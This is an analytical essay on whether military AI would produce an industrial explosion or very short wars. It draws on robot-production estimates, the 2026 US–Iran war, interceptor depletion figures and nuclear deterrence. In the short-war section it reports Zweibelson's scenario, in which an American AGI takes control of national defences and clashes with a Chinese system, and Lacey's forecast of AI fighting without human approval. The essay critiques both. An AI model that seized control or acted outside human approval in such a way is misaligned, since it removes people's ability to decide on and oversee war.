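A new factory in China usually takes ten to twelve months to build, or six to nine if money is no object. In most Western countries it takes at least two years. This delay is a particular problem for the toy example, in which each new factory immediately starts building others. A Western state that needed two years to build its first wave of factories would have little time left in a four-year war for a second.

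Estimates for the whole build-up differ even more widely. In 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd thinks converted car factories could bring production to a billion robots within five years of the necessary advances, though he says it could take much longer. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion good, affordable robots.

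Enemy action could lengthen any of these times. The special economic zones in AI 2027 would be obvious targets, and the scenario includes small autonomous drones that spies smuggle into a country and launch at data centres. An economy that doubles every year could recover from the loss of half its factories in a year. But if bombs hit the only plant that makes reducers, or the data centre that controls the robots, undamaged factories could stand idle. The safest design would spread production and computing over many sites and keep spare parts, though this would be somewhat slower.

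### The slow spread of general-purpose technologies

In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) give a historical reason to expect delays. They study general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, find uses almost everywhere and work best once other technologies have changed to suit them. Electricity and the computer are the standard examples, and Ding and Dafoe think AI will plausibly be another. Such technologies affect armed forces broadly and deeply, partly by making industry more productive, but these effects take decades to develop.

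Factories gained little when their owners simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came later, when owners redesigned their plants so that each machine had its own motor. Putting humanoid robots at benches designed for people might be a similar half-measure.

Ding and Dafoe also argue that these technologies favour armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in battle in 1904, but its weak electrical industry kept it from exploiting electricity as fully as Britain did. By their figures, Russia's electricity production per person did not exceed Britain's 1910 level before 1930. A country with an excellent military AI model but few robot makers might be in a similar position.

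Binder answers part of this well by arguing that human-level AI would be more like a skilled worker who arrives ready to start than a new kind of engine, and that it could also help with the redesign. He adds that a few years of delay hardly matter compared with the uncertainty about whether human-level AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. He is right about long-run economic growth, but if a war is decided in four years, the delay could last the whole war.

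He also answers the objection that some tasks will resist automation. If people still have to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 can move to that one, and output can grow about 20-fold before labour runs short. This is convincing on average, but the workers have to be in the right country and able to do the job, and the enemy must not stop them from working.

The person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum objects that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but shows very little about how likely it is. The objection seems fair, because Binder calculates how fast an economy without workers would grow, and the hardest part may be creating one.

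### How automated factories are now

Factories in the mid-2020s were far from running without people. The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived* cites an industry count of about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, or 177 for every 10,000 manufacturing workers. It also describes how General Motors tried in the 1980s to build a plant in Saginaw, Michigan, that could run without workers. The robots could not tell one car model from another or paint properly, and GM eventually closed the plant.

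Robots have become much better since then, and a few plants now come close to what GM wanted. The online magazine China-US Focus describes "dark factories" that can operate without human labour, and gives a Chang'an car plant in Chongqing as an example. But such a plant still needs parts, steel and machine tools from suppliers that employ people. An industrial explosion would require automating the whole chain, including mining, construction and repairs.

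Production of humanoids, the most flexible robots, is growing quickly from a small base. Denain and Rivière estimate that companies made about 16,000 in 2025 and that production has recently been doubling every six months. Most buyers wanted them for research or publicity, because they could not do much useful work. Output of robotic arms, which are already useful in factories, was about 570,000 and was doubling only every eight years.

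### Would authoritarian states grow faster?

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that an industrial explosion could shift power away from democracies, perhaps decisively. An authoritarian government might force its people to consume less and reinvest more, and might ignore environmental rules that slow construction. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether such a state could win the industrial race even after losing the race to AGI.

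A country with an automated economy could outgrow an equal rival within a few years by reinvesting more of its output. Suppose two such economies start at the same size and would double every year with full reinvestment. If one country reinvests 80 per cent of its output and the other 50 per cent, after four years the first economy will have grown 9.2-fold and the second fourfold. Automation would also remove an old constraint on a dictator's ambitions, since cutting rations would no longer weaken the workforce.

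But the democracy can keep up without being as harsh as the dictatorship. Suppose it begins by consuming half its output, then holds consumption at that initial amount while the economy grows. After four years its economy has grown 8.5-fold, almost as much as its rival's, and after five it is slightly ahead, because consumption has become a small part of a much larger economy. Voters might not accept even a frozen standard of living when they could see wealth growing around them, but it is much easier to ask for than a lower one.

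Democracies have also mobilised heavily when they felt threatened, as Britain did in the Second World War. If authoritarian states have an advantage in saving, it is probably greatest in the years before anyone feels threatened, when a democratic government would struggle to justify investing so much in factories. Under the assumptions of the toy example, those are also the years when reinvestment adds most to later output.

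The argument about regulation is harder to separate from the case of China. Chinese companies build factories faster than Western ones, and the country has a dense network of robot and component makers. Denain and Rivière say China's reducer industry moves quickly because suppliers, assemblers and customers are close together, and because companies invest aggressively and accept low profits. An authoritarian state without those industries would gain little from lax rules, just as tsarist Russia gained little from being early with electronic countermeasures. A democracy that expected a war could also suspend many of its rules, as the United States does in AI 2027. The evidence that China would have an advantage is much better than the evidence that authoritarian states in general would.

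## Forecasts of a short AI-run war, and the 2026 war with Iran

New factories affect a war only if it lasts until they start delivering. Even an automated economy that doubled every year would need a couple of years of war or warning to gain much by expanding. Some military writers expect a war between states with AGI to be over within days or even hours. If so, the weapons each side had at the start would decide the war, and conscription and factory conversion would come too late.

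### The argument for a very short war

James Lacey, who teaches at the US Marine Corps War College, describes such a war in *Humanity’s Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). In the first seconds, software agents defend their own side's networks and attack the enemy's, while satellites fight a similar battle in space. A few million cheap drones then probe the enemy's defences. Millions more follow to hit the most valuable targets and open corridors for missiles and aircraft. The AI learns from each wave and rewrites its own software, so by the end of the first day it may fight ten times as well as it did at the start.

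Lacey thinks any armed force that waits for people to approve its AI's moves will lose, because the enemy's AI will have acted many times before an officer can approve one. People would still decide whether to start the war, and they would write the AI's instructions beforehand, probably tens of thousands of pages.

Zweibelson (2026) opens *Strong Artificial Intelligence* with a scenario of an even shorter war. American and Chinese AGI systems have produced a century of scientific progress in a few years. On 27 May 2030 the American system takes control of the country's defences. Within 12 hours the Chinese system concludes that an attack is almost certain and strikes, and the two destroy each other. A few hours later nearly all advanced technology has stopped working, and neither side knows who won.

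Neither writer gives evidence for the steps that make the war short. Lacey assumes that AI will be able to improve itself within hours during a battle, and that faster decisions will produce a faster result. But a long-range attack drone of the kind Russia and Iran use flies at under 200 kilometres an hour, so it would take about an hour to cross the Taiwan Strait however quickly the software made decisions. American warships also have to return to port to reload after firing their missiles.

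Zweibelson assumes that each system can reach all the other side's advanced machines, including those not on a network, and that nobody can repair the machines afterwards. In his story the systems cannot harm people directly, but they send humanity back to the seventeenth century, when the world fed well under a billion people.

A war that opened with millions of long-range drones, as in Lacey's scenario, would also need a very large industrial effort before it began. Lacey notes that Ukraine makes eight million drones a year, but most of those are small FPV drones with a range of about 20 miles. The American LUCAS, a copy of an Iranian attack drone, can fly about 500 miles and costs $35,000, according to CSIS's April 2026 report *Last Rounds?*. At that price, five million would cost $175 billion. In the war with Iran, the United States did not have enough of them to match Iran's salvos.

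Lacey concedes that the loser might refuse to accept defeat, or that both sides might run out of drones and missiles before either had won. Soldiers would then have to fight on the ground in the traditional way. The war could then be a long one, in which production would matter again.

### Why AI might not be decisive

The best reply to these forecasts is an earlier paper, *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023). It argues that AI has done well in business because businesses give it plenty of representative data and fairly clear goals. Both tend to be missing in war, because the enemy hides, lies and changes its methods, while politicians and commanders disagree about what they are trying to achieve. An AI can estimate whether a truck in a video is carrying a missile, but someone has to decide whether destroying it is worth the risk to a nearby school.

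Lindsay compares war with eight conditions that suit machine learning, drawn up by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. War fails most of them. One condition is that what the system is learning should not change quickly. If AI speeds up a war, the data it learned from will go out of date sooner, which is a reason to doubt that an AI would improve tenfold in a day.

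Lindsay also revives an objection that the computer scientist David Parnas made in the 1980s to President Reagan's plan for an automated missile defence. Parnas pointed out that military software becomes reliable because engineers fix it in the field. A missile war would last 30 to 90 minutes, leaving no time for repairs, and nobody could test the system realistically beforehand. An AGI might repair its own software much faster than engineers, but it would still have to work out what had gone wrong, using information that the enemy was trying to falsify.

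Parts of Lindsay's argument are out of date. He called AGI "still just science fiction" and described AI as automated prediction, but by 2026 AI could carry out long programming tasks and a good deal of research. Lacey also has a partial answer to Lindsay's point about data, since the American armed forces have recorded many exercises and run thousands of simulations. But those recordings mostly show how Americans fight, and a more intelligent system still would not know about a weapon the enemy had kept secret.

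### Earlier forecasts of short wars

In 1914 many European leaders and soldiers expected the war to last only months. In 2022 the Russian government seems to have planned to take Kyiv within days. The Pentagon made a similar mistake in peacetime. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel at CSIS, says in *U.S. will need years to replenish stockpiles of advanced weapons* (Finley, 2026) that after the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States expected short regional wars and ordered few advanced missiles.

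Lacey compares his scenario to Jan Bloch's books on future war, which soldiers dismissed as fantasy before 1914. But Bloch correctly expected modern weapons to produce trench warfare and a ruinous stalemate, so his example is more useful to Lacey's critics.

Some wars are short. Prussia defeated Austria in seven weeks in 1866, and Israel defeated three of its neighbours in six days in 1967. But a quick victory ends a war only if the loser and its allies accept it. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 is perhaps the closest precedent for a decisive first engagement. It took six weeks, and the war in Europe then lasted almost five more years because Britain refused to make peace and Germany went on to attack the Soviet Union.

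This record is somewhat biased against forecasters. Governments rarely start wars they expect to be long, so the wars that happen include many that somebody was too optimistic about. The record is a good reason to distrust a government that promises a quick victory, but it does not rule out that AGI would deliver one.

### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. President Trump had suggested that the war would last only weeks, according to Tiền Phong's *Tổng thống Iran kêu gọi Mỹ tiến hành vòng đàm phán mới*. The attacks killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 39 days. The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire on 8 April, with Pakistan as mediator.

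After the ceasefire, talks in Islamabad failed and the United States began a naval blockade. Associated Press' *US launches new strikes on Iran, which fires back at Gulf states* (2026) reports that in June American aircraft bombed Iran again and Iran fired at Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan. Heavier fighting resumed on 8 July.

By early December the war was nine months old and at a stalemate. Iran was keeping the Strait of Hormuz closed until the United States met seven conditions, and the American blockade had redirected at least 163 vessels, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. Trump said he no longer needed an agreement.

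There is little evidence of what AI did in this war. Lacey claims that a Pentagon system, Smart Maven, made targeting five times as fast by combining hundreds of data sources, and that adding Anthropic's Claude increased the speed another tenfold. He says this made it possible to plan and carry out the 13,000 strikes, but he cites no source for either speedup. The war began the day after Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but the Pentagon had months to remove them, so it could still have been using Claude.

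CSIS confirms the number of targets but does not attribute it to AI. The pace was about 330 targets a day. In 1991 the American-led coalition carried out roughly 40,000 strikes on Iraq in 43 days, or about 930 a day, without modern AI. The two counts are not strictly comparable, since several strikes can hit one target, and the coalition had far more aircraft. AI may have let a smaller staff plan the campaign against Iran, or plan it faster, but the pace alone does not prove either.

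There is no sign that AI shortened the war. Planners could apparently find targets quickly, but Iran's government survived the loss of its leader and could still threaten shipping with mines. Lindsay had expected that AI would work best on stable, well-defined problems and that conflicts would remain protracted. Both expectations fit this war fairly well, the first because fixed military sites that planners had studied for years are among the most stable targets.

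The war is a weak test of Lacey's forecast, because the forecast assumes both opponents have AGI and Iran had nothing close to it. The United States was also fighting for limited aims and did not invade. But the war shows that a country with far better technology can win the opening battles and still be unable to end the fighting.

### Missiles fired and missiles made

American forces used some of their most advanced missiles far faster than industry could replace them. The table compares estimated use in the first 39 days with yearly production. Patriot and THAAD are ground-based interceptors that shoot down ballistic missiles, the SM-6 is a naval interceptor, and the Tomahawk is a cruise missile for attacking land targets. The figures for interceptors fired are CSIS estimates reported in Fox News' *US drains critical missile stockpiles in Iran war as yearslong rebuild looms*, and the Tomahawk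 figure is from Finley. Output and planned capacity come mainly from CSIS and from Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'*.

| Missile | Fired in 39 days | Recent output per year | Years of output fired | Planned capacity per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | 1,060–1,430 | about 600 | 1.8–2.4 | 2,000 |
| THAAD | 190–290 | 96 (capacity) | 2.0–3.0 | 400 |
| SM-6 | 190–370 | about 125 | 1.5–3.0 | over 500 |
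| Tomahawk | over 1,000 | under 200 | over 5 | over 1,000 |

The shortage was worse than these output figures suggest. *Iran war heats up while US weapon stocks remain depleted* (Winkie, 2026) reports that about half of all new Patriots go to allies and that the Pentagon was receiving only about 20 a month in July. The United States had received no new THAAD interceptors since August 2023.

The size of the stockpiles is secret, so CSIS estimates it from budget documents and press reports, and its estimates have changed. In April, according to Responsible Statecraft, it thought the United States might have fired 290 of 360 THAAD interceptors, or 80 per cent. By July it estimated that 234 to 278 remained from a prewar stock of 452, according to Task & Purpose's *It could take the US military 3 years to restock*. On those figures, the United States had used at most 48 per cent. The Pentagon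 denied that there was a shortage, but three people who knew its internal estimates told CNN that the CSIS analysis was accurate.

The air campaign continued even as these missiles ran low. Once American forces had destroyed much of Iran's air defence, their aircraft could fly closer and drop guided bombs. A bomb with a guidance kit costs less than $100,000, while a long-range cruise missile with the same explosive power costs $2.6 million. Iran's launches also fell by more than 80 per cent within a week, so the defenders needed fewer interceptors. Against China, which has much stronger air defences and thousands of missiles, neither change would come as quickly.

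The interceptors had no cheap substitute. Trump reportedly called off a major attack in July because of a shortage of them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026). Even if AI did speed up targeting, the bottleneck was the supply of interceptors.

New money would take years to help. CSIS estimates that about 52 months pass between a budget proposal and the delivery of the last missile it pays for. That includes 36 months to make the first missile and another 12 for the rest of the order, and the first missile can take longer when factories are at full capacity. In June Trump invoked the Defense Production Act to speed up production, but Cancian told Winkie that the effect would be small.

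### Nuclear weapons

Lacey barely mentions nuclear weapons, although the countries most likely to fight each other with AGI already have them. A government that had lost its drones, satellites and networks in the first hour could still threaten the winner's cities with nuclear attack. Fear of such an attack might prevent the war or keep it limited. If it didn't, nuclear weapons could destroy the factories along with the cities. In each case, two nuclear powers would mobilise less fully against each other than countries did in the 1940s.

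But a limited war can still be a long one for a country without nuclear weapons, as it has been for Ukraine.

AI might also weaken nuclear deterrence. It could help a country find submarines and mobile missile launchers by combining data from many sensors. It could also help the country break into command networks or guide a better missile defence. A country that thought it could destroy most of its rival's nuclear weapons and shoot down the rest might be willing to fight a long, fully mobilised conventional war. But the rival would have reason to fire its weapons before it lost them, or to let software decide when to fire, which could lead to a very short nuclear war.

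A defence would have to be almost perfect to remove the threat. Suppose 200 nuclear warheads survive a first strike and the defence has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one. If the failures are independent, the chance of stopping all 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. Even a 50 per cent chance of stopping them all would require a success rate of roughly 99.7 per cent per warhead.

Park writes in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that interception rates in the war with Iran were high, but that some missiles got through, killing or injuring people and badly damaging bases. Those missiles carried conventional explosives. Parnas's objection also applies, because the defence would have to work the first time against decoys that nobody had seen before. Zweibelson's scenario assumes that AGI solves this problem by 2030.

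Nuclear deterrence between the United States, Russia and China therefore seems likely to survive the early stages of military AI. A country with only a few dozen warheads has more reason to worry. Even when deterrence works, it does not prevent every attack. America's nuclear weapons, for example, did not stop Iran from firing ballistic missiles at American bases.

### Mobilising before the war

If a war will end before factories can raise output, a state has to mobilise in peacetime. The Patriot figures show how much more a stockpile matters than production in a short war. A state that starts with S interceptors, fires u a day and receives p a day will run out after S / (u − p) days. In the first 39 days of the war with Iran, American forces fired an average of 27 to 37 Patriot interceptors a day.

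| Situation | Lasts at 27 a day | Lasts at 37 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2,330 in stock, 600 made a year | 92 days | 66 days |
| 2,330 in stock, 2,000 made a year | 108 days | 74 days |
| 4,330 in stock, 600 made a year | 171 days | 122 days |

More than tripling production adds only 8 to 16 days. Running the larger factory for one year before the war and storing its output would have added about two months or more. The calculation makes the optimistic assumption that American forces receive every new missile.

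The United States has begun to prepare in this way. The Pentagon used to buy missiles one year at a time, but in the summer of 2026 it signed seven-year contracts worth $58.6 billion for Patriots and $35.3 billion for THAAD interceptors, according to Gulf News. In August it gave arms makers three weeks to present plans for much faster production, according to Ynet's *Pentagon warns arms makers to accelerate output as U.S. munitions crisis grows* (2026). Most of the added capacity is still under construction.

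This mobilisation is small by the standards of the world wars. The administration asked for $116 billion for munitions in the 2027 budget and a supplementary request. That is about 0.4 per cent of GDP, the same share as the Manhattan Project at its peak. The whole proposed defence budget of $1.5 trillion is roughly 5 per cent of GDP. Nobody has to join the army, and companies expand because the government guarantees to buy from them.

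It could last much longer than a wartime mobilisation, though. When a war ends, governments come under pressure to cut spending. A state that fears a decisive first attack has no such end point, and it will have reason to keep preparing as long as its rival does. In Zweibelson's story, the two years before the war are an "AI Cold War" of great prosperity and constant military preparation.

The end of the real Cold War suggests that governments can reverse this kind of mobilisation. In 1993 the Pentagon told defence executives that it could no longer support so many companies, and the number of main contractors eventually fell from 51 to five, according to CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*. Spare capacity came to look like waste. Even during a threat, it is harder to get money for missiles, which sit in bunkers, than for ships and aircraft, which are visible and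 useful for decades.

Large stockpiles also suit missiles better than drones. A missile typically has a shelf life of 20 years, so a state can build up a stock slowly. A drone may become useless within months if the enemy learns to jam it. A state might therefore do better to store motors and batteries, keep spare factory capacity and update the drones' software constantly, though it would then start a war with fewer finished drones.
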